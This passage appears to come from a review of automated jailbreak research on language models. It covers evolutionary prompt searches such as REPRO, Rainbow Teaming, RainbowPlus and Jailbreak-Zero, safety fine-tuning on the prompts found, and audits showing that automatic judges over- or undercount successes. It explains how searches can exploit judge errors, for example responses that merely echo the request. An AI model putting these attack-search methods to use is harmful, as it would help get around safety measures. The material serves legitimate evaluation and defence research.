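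A search can also increase the error rate by favouring whatever the judge tends to accept. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports an experiment, unrelated to jailbreaks, that trained a model to satisfy three judges at once. The share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a fourth judge, not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%, while the model's true accuracy did not change. Training optimises against a judge more strongly than a few generations of search do, but the result suggests that adding a separate judge at the end may not remove all the errors.

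Repeated tries can give stronger evidence of success if researchers look at more than the first acceptance. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found, using human labels for 400 responses, that false positives often affected repeated sampling less than a single try. Most of its runs contained several harmful responses, so one misjudged response rarely decided the outcome. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a single acceptance was weak evidence of success for some attacks, particularly those that rely on sampling. REPRO tests its whole starting population, so it could have reported how many of the 24 responses the judge accepted, which would matter because ten acceptances are much stronger evidence than one.

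Isolated judge errors are less of a concern in REPRO's search for a single prompt that works on all 50 AdvBench requests. The search found one for each of three target models. If a prompt really worked on only 45 requests, the judge would have to misjudge all five failures. With independent errors at a 2% rate, the probability of that is about three in a billion. Judge errors could plausibly account for one or two of the successes, but not many more unless the prompt caused the judge to repeat the same mistake.

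Getting this evidence took many queries, however. Each candidate needed 50, and the search on Llama-3.1-8B ran for 193 generations of up to 18 candidates, or as many as 174,000 queries. Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested each prompt only on the 50 requests used to find it, so it is unclear whether the prompts would work on new ones.

### How strict REPRO's judge was

To check whether Qwen3-8B was too lenient, Alotaibi and Ahmed had GPT-4 and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model grade 365 of the saved responses. They write that Qwen3-8B was the strictest of the three judges and that using either of the others would have raised REPRO's success rate.

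The paper's table shows that Qwen3-8B was the most lenient of the three judges. It accepted 237 responses, while Mistral accepted 223 and GPT-4 accepted 189. GPT-4 rejected 54 (23%) of the responses Qwen3-8B had accepted, and accepted only six that Qwen3-8B had rejected. Swapped column labels cannot explain the conflict with the paper's claim that Qwen3-8B is strict, because Qwen3-8B would then have accepted 189 responses in one comparison and 223 in the other. GPT-4 also makes mistakes, so some of the 54 may have been real successes. But the numbers don't support the supposed strictness of Qwen3-8B, which the paper treats as its strongest evidence against inflated results.

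They also regraded REPRO's successful attacks, and all of them met the written criteria of JailbreakBench and HarmBench. This test was limited because they did not use the grading models that the benchmarks specify. They think the most valuable next step is to have both humans and a judge not used in the search grade the same responses.

### Baselines from other papers

Alotaibi and Ahmed did not rerun any of the attacks they compare REPRO with. They took the success rates from papers that used different judges, query limits and model versions, and they say the tables are not a controlled comparison. PAIR, for example, was designed for about 20 queries per request, fewer than REPRO uses on its starting population.

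The GPT-4 row for HarmBench lists success rates of 38.5% for PAIR, 43.7% for TAP and 100% for REPRO. The PAIR and TAP figures come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, while REPRO attacked GPT-4o. When He and colleagues ran PAIR and TAP on GPT-4o with HarmBench's 200 standard requests and up to 100 queries each, PAIR succeeded 78.5% of the time and TAP 85.0%. ReNeLLM reached 98.5% with an average of 3.8 queries. Most of REPRO's apparent lead over PAIR and TAP may therefore come from differences in test conditions.

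The newer figures have a similar weakness, because He and colleagues also stop at the first response that their judge, Llama Guard 4, counts as a success. Equal budgets give every attack the same number of chances to benefit from a judge's mistake, but some attacks produce responses that a judge misclassifies more often. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two systems differ only in how accurately the judge scores their outputs, and their measured success rates average 60% and 46%.

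### What the ablation established

Alotaibi and Ahmed removed parts of the system one at a time to see how much each contributes. They ran this ablation on 50 JailbreakBench requests, with a limit of 100 generations and no stored prompts from earlier runs.

| Version of REPRO | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 98% |
| Without recombining prompts | 90% | 90% |
| Without learning which changes work | 88% | 90% |
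| Without keeping the best prompts | 90% | 94% |
| Without analysing failures | 100% | 94% |

The full system did at least as well as every reduced version. In a test of all five versions together, success rates differed on GPT-4o mini (p = 0.002) but showed no clear difference on Llama-3.3-70B (p = 0.30).

The ablation could not establish which parts were responsible, because it used too few requests for any comparison to reach significance. The test for comparing two versions counts only the requests that one solved and the other did not, and there were never more than six of these. Even if the full system had solved all six, this would happen by chance about 3% of the time, which is above the 1.25% threshold corrected for four comparisons. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimate that they would have needed 93 to 140 requests. They also ran each version only once, so a difference of five requests may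 partly be due to chance.

The ablation did not remove the Pareto selection, so it provides no evidence that searching with several goals helped. It also did not test a version without evolution, which would keep writing new variants of the starting prompt until the judge accepted a response. More than half of the logged runs ended with the starting population, so that version might have solved most of the requests too.

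## Rainbow Teaming: searching for variety to train safer models

REPRO ends a run at the first response its judge accepts, so it finds only one weakness per request. Training a model to resist attacks requires examples of many weaknesses, because a model that has learned to refuse one kind of prompt may still answer another. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) makes variety part of the search.

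Rainbow Teaming used quality-diversity search, a family of evolutionary methods that look for candidates that score well and differ from one another. It built on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Mouret and Clune (2015) tested on neural networks and soft robots in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a score and a few features in which candidates can differ. For robot designs, the score might be speed and the features height and weight. MAP-Elites divides each feature into ranges to form a grid, called the archive, and looks for the fastest robot in each cell. This means it looks for the fastest tall, heavy robot even if every short robot is faster.

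### One update of the archive

In Rainbow Teaming, the features are the risk category (the type of harm, such as fraud or cybercrime) and the attack style (the general way the prompt tries to get an answer). This small archive has three of each, and the numbers are the scores of the best candidates so far.

| | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.9 | 0.4 | empty |
| Risk B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
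| Risk C | empty | 0.6 | 0.3 |

MAP-Elites picks an occupied cell at random, say risk B with style 1, makes a changed copy of the candidate in it, and measures the copy's features and score. Suppose the copy belongs to risk B and style 2 and scores 0.35. It replaces the candidate there, which scored 0.2, while its parent stays in its cell. If the copy had belonged to risk A and style 1, it would have needed a score above 0.9 to replace the candidate there. Any score would have been enough for the empty cell for risk A and style 3.

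The new candidate is still one of the weakest in the archive, and a genetic algorithm that kept only the best three would have discarded it. MAP-Elites keeps it partly because a small change can turn a mediocre candidate in one cell into a good one for another. Samvelyan and colleagues call such candidates stepping stones. Their search did worse when they generated every prompt from scratch or when they allowed changes only within a cell.

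Rainbow Teaming picks the destination cell first, favouring cells with low scores, and a language model rewrites the parent prompt to suit that cell. A judge then compares the target model's responses to the new prompt and to the cell's current one, and the prompt that drew the more harmful response stays in the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred comparisons because a numerical score has a maximum, and candidates that reach it all look equally good. When they used Llama Guard's probability of an unsafe response instead, the success rate rose according to Llama Guard but fell according to GPT-4, and the archive almost stopped changing once scores neared the maximum.

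Because the search chooses the cell in advance, no step checks that the finished prompt belongs there. The final evaluation partly makes up for this, since Llama Guard counted a success only if the response violated the cell's risk category, but there was no such check for attack style.

### How an archive differs from a Pareto front

NSGA-II also returns a varied set of prompts, but they vary in how they trade off the scores. Ten prompts on a Pareto front could balance success and relevance in ten different ways and still all be rewordings of one trick. A developer could then deal with all ten by fixing one weakness.

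Making the risk category a goal would not help, because a goal must have a better and a worse direction, and fraud is neither better nor worse than cybercrime. A front also omits the best candidate in a region if a candidate from another region dominates it. In the small archive above, where each candidate has a single score, the front would contain only the candidate that scored 0.9.

The archive has the opposite limitation. It keeps only one prompt per cell, so it cannot hold both the most harmful and the most relevant prompt for the same risk and style. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* (2025) belongs to a line of work that combines the two ideas by keeping a Pareto front in each cell.

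Filling every cell does not guarantee variety, because one effective prompt with small edits could occupy many cells. Rainbow Teaming therefore discards a new prompt if its wording overlaps too much with its parent's. This filter removed about 24% of new prompts. Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the average overlap between the archive's prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1.

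### What the archives contained

The main experiments combined ten risk categories with ten attack styles to make 100 cells, and ran for 2,000 iterations. Each iteration generated at least 16 prompts, so a run produced at least 32,000 candidates. The search kept the best prompt found for each cell. By GPT-4's grading, about 92% of these final prompts worked on the 7B chat version of Llama 2 and on Llama 3 8B, and 98% worked on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

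Four of the researchers checked 100 responses from a mixture of archives. They judged 70% unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. GPT-4 agreed with the researchers 81% of the time and Llama Guard 78%, while the researchers agreed with one another 83% of the time.

However, a response can be unsafe without giving the help that a particular request asked for. Samvelyan and colleagues also generated 1,000 prompts for JailbreakBench's 100 harmful behaviours and allowed four responses to each. The benchmark's own classifier counted eight prompts as successful, covering seven behaviours, while Llama Guard counted 66, covering 41. PAIR did worse with the same rewriting model, with one successful prompt according to the benchmark's classifier and 14 according to Llama Guard, so these behaviours were hard targets. But the 92% mostly shows that Llama 2 could produce unsafe text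 in nearly every category, which is a weaker finding than showing that it would help with nearly any crime.

The prompts transferred unevenly between models. Those evolved on Llama 3 worked 82% of the time on Mistral, but those evolved on Mistral worked 1% of the time on Llama 2. A developer who wants training data for a fairly robust model would therefore probably do better to run the search on that model, even though the search would succeed sooner on a weaker one.

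### Training on the discovered prompts

For the defensive experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times on Llama 2 7B chat and collected 1,500 prompts. They used 12 of the resulting archives (1,200 prompts) for training and kept three (300 prompts) for testing. The larger Llama 2 70B chat, with a system prompt written for the purpose, supplied a safe refusal for each training prompt. They then fine-tuned the 7B model on these pairs, training it further to give the refusals itself.

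| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success on the 300 test prompts, GPT-4 as judge | 92% | 0.3% |
| Attack success on the 300 test prompts, Llama Guard as judge | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR's success on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Safety score from a reward model | 0.883 | 0.897 |
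| Helpfulness score from a reward model | 0.518 | 0.513 |
| Attack success of a new search, GPT-4 as judge | 92% | 39% |

A rate of 0.3% is one success in 300. The test prompts came from separate runs but used the same method, categories and target model, so many probably closely resembled the training prompts. PAIR is a different method, so its fall to zero is better evidence that the training carried over. However, PAIR's success rate was only 14% before the training. That figure seems to refer to the 14 successful prompts mentioned above, which covered only 11 of the 100 behaviours.

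The new search on the hardened model is the most informative test. The 300 test prompts exploited weaknesses of the old model, and training had removed nearly all of those. The new search could target the remaining weaknesses, and it still filled 39% of the archive with successful prompts. This gap is why Nasr and colleagues want defences tested with adaptive attacks. Still, a fall from 92% to 39% at the same search budget is a large improvement for 1,200 training examples.

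Scores on both general-ability benchmarks fell by less than one point. But every training example paired an attack with a refusal, so the model may also have learned to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. The benchmarks' mathematics problems and exam questions would not reveal this, and Samvelyan and colleagues report no refusal rate for harmless requests. They attribute the small drop in helpfulness to training only on attacks, and expect that adding ordinary helpful examples would prevent it.

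Another Rainbow Teaming experiment showed this side effect. Adding Llama 2's original safety-focused system prompt, without any training, cut the search's success rate from 92% to 51%, but the model then sometimes refused innocent questions. A fair comparison of the two defences would need to measure how much harmless use each one blocks.

### Keeping several prompts per cell

Samvelyan and colleagues needed 15 runs to collect their 1,500 prompts because each cell holds only one prompt. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes that limit and keeps every new prompt for which a judge model gives the response a probability above 0.6 of being unsafe. After 1,000 iterations on Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral, its archive held an average of 10,418 prompts, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

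The abstract reports this number alongside a success rate of 95.6%, compared with 54.4% for Rainbow Teaming, but this number and the 95.6% come from different versions of the method. The 95.6% is for a version reduced to the best prompt in each cell. The full collection had a success rate of 87.4% with the same starting prompts.

That is still a wide lead, though Rainbow Teaming may have performed worse than it could have. Dang and colleagues ran it for half as many iterations as in the original experiments and used a model with 3 billion parameters, instead of 70 billion, to write the new prompts. On Gemma-2-9B, Rainbow Teaming's success rate was below 6% with five of the six sets of starting prompts.

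RainbowPlus also brings back the numerical score that Samvelyan and colleagues had rejected. A small version of Llama Guard 3 guides the search, and a larger version of the same classifier calculates the reported success rate, so the two may make the same errors. In Rainbow Teaming's own test, ranking by Llama Guard had improved results only as measured by Llama Guard.

It is also unclear how many different weaknesses the 10,418 prompts expose. Measuring the overlap between so many texts takes a lot of computation, so Dang and colleagues measured it only for the version with one prompt per cell, which was about as varied as Rainbow Teaming's archive. The other ten thousand prompts could be new attacks or rewordings of the same ones.

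RainbowPlus was faster than Rainbow Teaming on two of four models and slower on the other two. It did poorly on the closed models, succeeding on 29.0% of HarmBench's 400 requests against GPT-4o mini and 6.0% against GPT-4.1 nano. AutoDAN-Turbo, a successor to AutoDAN, reached 26.8% and 20.5% on the same two models.

### What counts as a different weakness

Both archives depend on hand-chosen features, which determine what a developer can learn from the result. Mitra (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, evolved attack strategies instead of wording. Each candidate is a combination of labelled parts, from which the program assembles the prompt. The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six ways of presenting the text and six ranges of prompt length, so a safety team can sort the successful attacks by label.

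According to the labels, the models had different weaknesses. One strategy worked on Gemini 2.0 Flash while GPT-4o mini refused it, and another worked on GPT-4o mini but got only ambiguous answers from Gemini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave ambiguous answers to all six strategies. These answers all received the same score, so the search had no basis for ranking the candidates. Mitra suggests that how a model refuses may matter as well as how often, but does not conclude that Claude would resist a larger search.

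The search filled only 36 of the 216 cells. Mouret and Clune note that a cell can stay empty because the search failed or because no candidate could belong there, and both may apply here. The search was small, with 30 candidates for 30 generations. The length of an assembled prompt also depends largely on its other parts, so some combinations may be impossible.

Mitra's map is still rough. The judge looked for refusal phrases and misclassified about 12% of a sample of 50 responses. Every prompt also used the same generic placeholder instead of a real harmful request, so a success shows that the model went along with the strategy, but not whether it would have given useful help with anything dangerous.

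Shelar and Desell (2026) dropped the fixed grid in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*. Their search groups similar prompts into species and usually picks parents from within a species, so that one successful family of prompts does not take over the population. They compared two definitions of "similar". One measures the distance between the prompts' embeddings, and the other asks a language model whether two prompts imply each other.

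They also compared two ways of grouping prompts into species. The first gathers prompts around the highest-scoring member. The second links neighbours into chains, so two prompts with little in common can share a species if intermediate prompts connect them. They ran each combination ten times on Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 evaluations per run, and based fitness on an OpenAI moderation score for illicit content.

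| Similarity measure | Grouping | Median number of species | Median fitness of the top 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Around a leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chains | 55 | 0.80 |
| Mutual implication | Around a leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Mutual implication | Chains | 2 | 0.80 |
| None | No species | – | 0.60 |

Chains did better with both measures, but the results varied so much between runs that the differences could be due to chance. The effect on variety was clearer. With mutual implication, chains merged almost everything into one species. The top prompts still scored as well as any, but many were near-copies. Among the ungrouped prompts that scored above 0.9, 34 of 70 were on the topic of a single starting prompt. With embeddings and chains, the 21 species whose best member scored above 0.9 covered 20 topics.

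The top prompts became more alike over time in every version of the search, including those with dozens of species. A high score or a large number of species therefore doesn't show that a search has found many different weaknesses. Shelar and Desell recommend reporting fitness, species, diversity and topic coverage together.

### Coverage, diversity and fidelity

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, measured how much of one kind of variety is lost by gaining another. They had a language model write thousands of attack prompts from descriptions of 14 safety policies, without a list of specific requests. A prompt counted as a success only if all five of the target's responses to it were unsafe.

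Coverage is the share of policies for which more than 10% of the prompts succeed. Diversity is the average number of separate topics among up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy. Fidelity measures how closely the prompts resemble real users' language:

fidelity = average over policies of (perplexity of real user prompts / perplexity of generated prompts)

Both perplexities come from a GPT-2 model trained on conversations that ChatGPT users shared. A fidelity of 0.5 means that the generated prompts are roughly twice as surprising as real ones.

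Hu and colleagues then trained the attacking model on its own successes and failures against Llama 3.1 8B and varied the training data to favour different goals.

| Attacking model | Policies covered (of 14) | Average success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 9 | 21.1% | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Trained for success | 13 | 56.2% | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Trained for success and diversity | 12 | 52.5% | 346.4 | 0.436 |
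| Trained for success and fidelity | 12 | 50.9% | 169.2 | 0.553 |
| Trained for all three | 12 | 48.4% | 321.0 | 0.506 |

Training for success alone raised coverage but made the prompts more repetitive and less like real users' language. Removing near-duplicates from the training data nearly doubled the number of topics and lowered the success rate by only a little under four points. Improving fidelity to real users' language lowered success slightly more and also reduced diversity somewhat. The model trained for all three goals beat the untrained one on every measure. Hu and colleagues call their approach Pareto-optimal, but this comparison does not rule out a better attacker.

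They recommend coverage for discovering risks, diversity for safety training, and fidelity for estimating how often a product gives unsafe answers to its actual users. This division makes sense because a strange prompt can reveal an unknown weakness but doesn't help much in estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use. Fidelity is limited even for that estimate, since most shared conversations are innocent and people trying to misuse a model may write differently.

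A model may learn to refuse only prompts that resemble its training examples, which is the reason for making those examples diverse. Rainbow Teaming is based on the same idea, but Samvelyan and colleagues did not compare their training set with an equally large, more repetitive one. Their results show that training on varied prompts helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from the variety.

The Rainbow Teaming paper predicted that alternating between search and training would keep making a model more robust. Hu and colleagues tried this with two rounds of safety training on a Llama 3 8B model. A fixed attacking model succeeded with 21.1% of its prompts before the training, 17.5% after one round and 13.7% after two. When they retrained the attacker against the model after each round, its success rate fell more slowly, from 48.4% to 42.1% and then 39.4%.

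The final figure is close to the 39% from Rainbow Teaming's second search, but it indicates a weaker defence. Rainbow Teaming's figure is the share of cells for which a long search found a working prompt, whereas Jailbreak-Zero's is the share of all generated prompts that worked, under a stricter definition of success. After two rounds, the retrained attacker's prompts still covered 306 topics per policy, compared with 321 before any training, so the safety training had hardly narrowed the range of subjects on which attacks succeeded.

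## Do reported successes count real ones? Audits of automatic judges

Because a single search may produce thousands of responses to grade, nearly all published success rates come from automatic judges rather than people. Several audits in 2026 compared these judges with one another or with human graders. They found that judges overcounted successes in some cases and undercounted them in others, with some errors large enough to reverse the ranking of attacks.

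### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, like the one used in AutoDAN. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same response, but it checks only whether the model refused using one of the listed phrases.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. HarmBench's classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 13B, takes a request and a response and predicts whether the response carries out the requested behaviour. Moderation classifiers instead look for harmful content in general, so they may flag an abusive rant that doesn't answer the request or miss dangerous instructions written in a neutral tone.

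The third kind is a general language model with written grading instructions. These can be a single yes-or-no question or a rubric that breaks the decision into parts. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a widely used rubric:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge also rates the response from 1 to 5 for specificity and for convincingness, and the program rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. For example, if a response does not refuse and gets 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness, the ratings become 0.75 and 0.5, and the score is 0.625. If the judge had called the same response a refusal, the score would have been 0. An empty response that gets 1 on both ratings also scores 0, even if it is not a refusal. Many later studies count a score above 0.5 as a success.

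Souly and colleagues tested nine automatic judges on 1,361 responses that five people had graded. On a scale from 0 to 1, the list of refusal phrases overestimated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while the rubric, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, overestimated it by 0.01. They also compared how the judges and people ranked the jailbreaks by effectiveness against GPT-3.5. The rubric's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.85. The phrase list's ranking correlated with it at −0.39, so the list tended to rank highest the jailbreaks that people ranked low.

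Their explanation is that jailbreaks often make models less capable. They tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained away its refusals, so that only the quality of its answers could change. The jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions. A judge that checks only for refusals gives a jailbreak full credit for compliance without deducting for the lost quality.

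### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B in October 2026, using the same 50 AdvBench requests for each. They judged the responses with a list of refusal phrases, a fine-tuned classifier from an earlier jailbreak study, and Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric. These are the average success rates over the three models.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
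|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasive prompts | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| In-context examples | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The attack that uses low-resource languages (those with little training data) ranks first under two judges and last under the third. The judges' order of strictness also changes from attack to attack. The classifier accepted far more of the low-resource-language responses than the rubric judge did, but none of DeepInception's. On Vicuna, AutoDAN's success rate was 100% under the phrase list, 4% under the classifier and 64% under the rubric judge. For persuasive prompts on Vicuna, the rubric judge was more lenient than the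 phrase list, counting 100% as successes compared with 92%.

The rubric judge's figures are probably the most informative, but they are not ground truth. Nobody checked the judge, Qwen3-30B, against human labels in this experiment, and Souly and colleagues had validated the rubric with a different model. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts, which scored highest under its own grading, although the responses it graded were written by the target models.

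The average rubric scores are almost identical to the success rates. For AutoDAN on Vicuna, for example, the average score was 0.6375 and the success rate was 64%. Qwen3-30B must therefore have scored nearly every response close to 0 or 1, so the graded scale worked much like a yes-or-no question.

### Responses that only repeat the request

Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 low-resource-language responses from Vicuna that a scoring model had selected for the classifier. In 31 of them, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English, probably because it treated the prompt as a translation task.

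The phrase list counted a success for all 50 requests and the classifier for 40. If the classifier graded the same 50 responses, as the study's description implies, it must have accepted at least 21 of the 31 echoes, because it rejected only ten responses. The rubric judge counted a success for only three of the 50 requests.

Echoes are also a problem for embedding similarity, which BlackDAN uses to measure relevance. An exact copy of the request would get the highest possible score, 1, while a real answer would normally score lower because it uses other words and adds details.

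Near-copies and refusals that restate the request therefore probably outscore real answers often. This is an inference, because Nguyen and colleagues did not compute embeddings for the 31 echoes, and BlackDAN's developers did not report similarity scores for their responses.

Research outside jailbreaking also suggests that embedding similarity can miss differences in meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes it as reflecting mainly topic and leaving out other information, such as negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example of two sentences about grant funding that differ by two words and have a similarity of 0.96. Changing one of them to mean the opposite raised the similarity to 0.98. A measure that can miss a negation may also fail to distinguish an answer from a refusal on the same topic.

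The closest measured evidence is in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025), which tested embedding models that search engines use to match documents to questions. The test compared a document that contained the answer among unrelated sentences with one that repeated the name in the question but lacked the answer. The models scored the document with the answer higher less than 10% of the time.

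Fayyaz and colleagues designed that test to combine several known weaknesses. When the documents differed only in whether the opening sentence contained the answer, the better models preferred the one with the answer. Embeddings therefore carry some information about answers, but repeated wording can outweigh it. BlackDAN also uses a different embedding model, so the 10% figure does not apply to it directly.

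In a search like BlackDAN's, an echo could survive as an extreme of the front, as the on-topic refusal D could in the earlier example. A minimum harmfulness score would remove the echo only if the harmfulness classifier rejected echoes, but the classifier in the October study accepted most of them.

Echoes can be hard for human graders to label too. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the researchers added a rule to the labelling guide after the first round that labellers should mark a response as a refusal if it keeps the request's frame but not its content.

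Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, built a judge to deal with this problem. A language model receives only the response and reconstructs the request that its content would answer, ignoring anything the response merely repeats or refuses. If nothing is left, the response fails. Otherwise, the judge generates five decoys, similar requests for slightly different things, and compares the reconstruction with each one to determine which of the two, if either, matches the original request. The response counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

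The reconstruction method made the results depend less on the model used as the judge. With a direct question and fixed instructions, the success rate of one GCG variant ranged from 6% to 88% across three judge models. Reconstruction shrank that range from 82 points to 12. But it misses many real successes, because a harmful response may be too incomplete to reveal what the request was. Davis and colleagues accept this because they consider false successes the bigger problem in published rates.

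### The "coin flip" audit

Comparing judges with one another shows that they disagree, but not which are wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, from March 2026, compared judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels. The researchers used 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests to attack four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. The attacks were plain requests with repeated sampling, GCG, a version of GCG that optimises for a judge's score, PAIR, and Best-of-N.

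The fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, a small model trained on the rubric's scores, graded the responses first. People then labelled only the responses it scored above 0.5. They used a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance) and counted 3 or more as harmful. The labels measured compliance rather than accuracy, so instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

The paper's text must have swapped two percentages. It reports 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The text also reports that the number of responses falls at each step from 1 to 5, so the top three levels, which count as harmful, can hold at most 60% of the responses. People therefore rejected nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT had accepted. This is not StrongREJECT's error rate for any particular attack, because the number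 of labels varied between attacks, and Best-of-N could make up to 10,000 tries per request.

The audit then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Their accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target model. On plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for responses from Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

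A different threshold for calling a response harmful would not have helped much, because harmful responses often didn't score higher than harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one 64% of the time with GCG and 48% of the time with the version of GCG that optimises for a judge's score, compared with 50% for guessing.

These accuracies are low partly because the test included only responses that StrongREJECT had accepted. That left out the easy refusals, and every harmless response that remained was one StrongREJECT had wrongly accepted. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 responses, including 900 plain refusals. If it is right about all the refusals and half of the rest, its accuracy is 95%, but a test without the refusals would put it at 50%. The audit also cannot show how many real jailbreaks StrongREJECT missed, since nobody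 labelled the responses it had rejected. Still, reported successes are the responses a judge accepts, so errors among those matter most for a success rate.

The researchers corrected for the errors by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that people also considered harmful. In their example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. A hypothetical attack with a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 0.3 would have a corrected rate of 27%, lower than the 35% for an attack with a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 0.7.

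This correction can be too harsh when the judge accepted several responses to the same request. If the precision is 0.3 and the errors are independent, one accepted response has a 30% chance of being harmful, but five have an 83% chance of including at least one harmful response. The audit therefore recommends collecting several accepted responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

### How judge errors change a success rate

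Judges also miss real successes, which lowers the reported rate. Nguyen and colleagues and *Comparison requires valid measurement* both give the general formula:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failures that it accepts.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) combined three automatic evaluators and checked them against 600 human labels. They matched the human labels on 89.0% of the responses, counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes, and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

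If a model's true attack success rate were 50%, this judge would report about 39%. If the true rate were 2%, it would report 3.8%, and about 60% of the reported successes would be false. The same judge can therefore make a weak model look safer than it is and a strong model look less safe. The second case is plausible because Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rarely produced successful attacks in the leaderboard's preliminary runs.

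Some judges have much larger errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four open models as judges on 596 responses that people had labelled for HarmBench. Recall, the same quantity as TPR, is the share of harmful responses that the judge accepted. The last column is calculated from the other two and the share of responses that people called harmful, which works out at 45%.

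| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Gao recommends multiplying success rates by precision, which lowers the classifier's 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. But this also lowers the other three judges' rates, which are already too low. Solving the formula above for α corrects both kinds of error, but it requires labels for rejected responses as well as accepted ones. Gao did not tune the instructions for the three general models, so better wording might have improved their recall.

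HarmBench's classifier judged 90% of the responses correctly in Gao's test, but as few as 45% in part of the coin flip audit. Gao used the set that HarmBench's developers built to validate the classifier, while the audit used responses that had already passed another judge. A judge's accuracy on one set of responses may therefore not hold for another, even when the requests come from the same source.

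### Searching against a judge

When a judge also supplies the fitness score, a prompt that misleads it can become a parent, and its children may mislead the judge in the same way.

Suppose 10% of the prompts in a population produce echoes, which the judge always accepts. The judge accepts responses to the other 90% half the time. If the search chooses parents in proportion to how often the judge accepts their responses, and children resemble their parents, the ratio of echo prompts to the rest doubles every generation. After four generations, echo prompts make up 64% of the population. The judge's error rate on each kind of response has not changed, but the search now produces far more of the responses that the judge gets wrong.

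*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* warns of this effect in a method that repeatedly retrains an attacking model on a judge's scores. The method requires a judge that gives low scores to empty responses and toxic gibberish, because a search could otherwise learn to produce them.

*ATTCK-R* (2026) describes an attack carried out over long conversations. As in REPRO, the same judge guides the attacker and decides whether the attack succeeded. The researchers tested three candidate judges on 279 conversations labelled by two people. Measured by F1, which combines precision and recall, GPT-OSS-20B scored 86%, GPT-4o mini 66%, and Qwen3-8B, which REPRO uses, 62%.

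They also estimated that their judge accepts 12% of failures and misses 15% of successes, and that the resulting error in the success rate is about 2.5 points. By the formula above, the error is that small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. At a true rate of 10%, the measured rate would be 19%. These estimates also come from one set of conversations, and a search may move towards cases where the judge does worse.

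The coin flip audit looked for signs of this by following attacks as they progressed. Among the responses that StrongREJECT accepted, people did not consistently rate later ones as more harmful than earlier ones, nor were later ones easier for the other judges to classify. This suggests that the attacks mainly overcame refusals and did not make the answers more harmful. Optimising may still have helped by producing more accepted responses.

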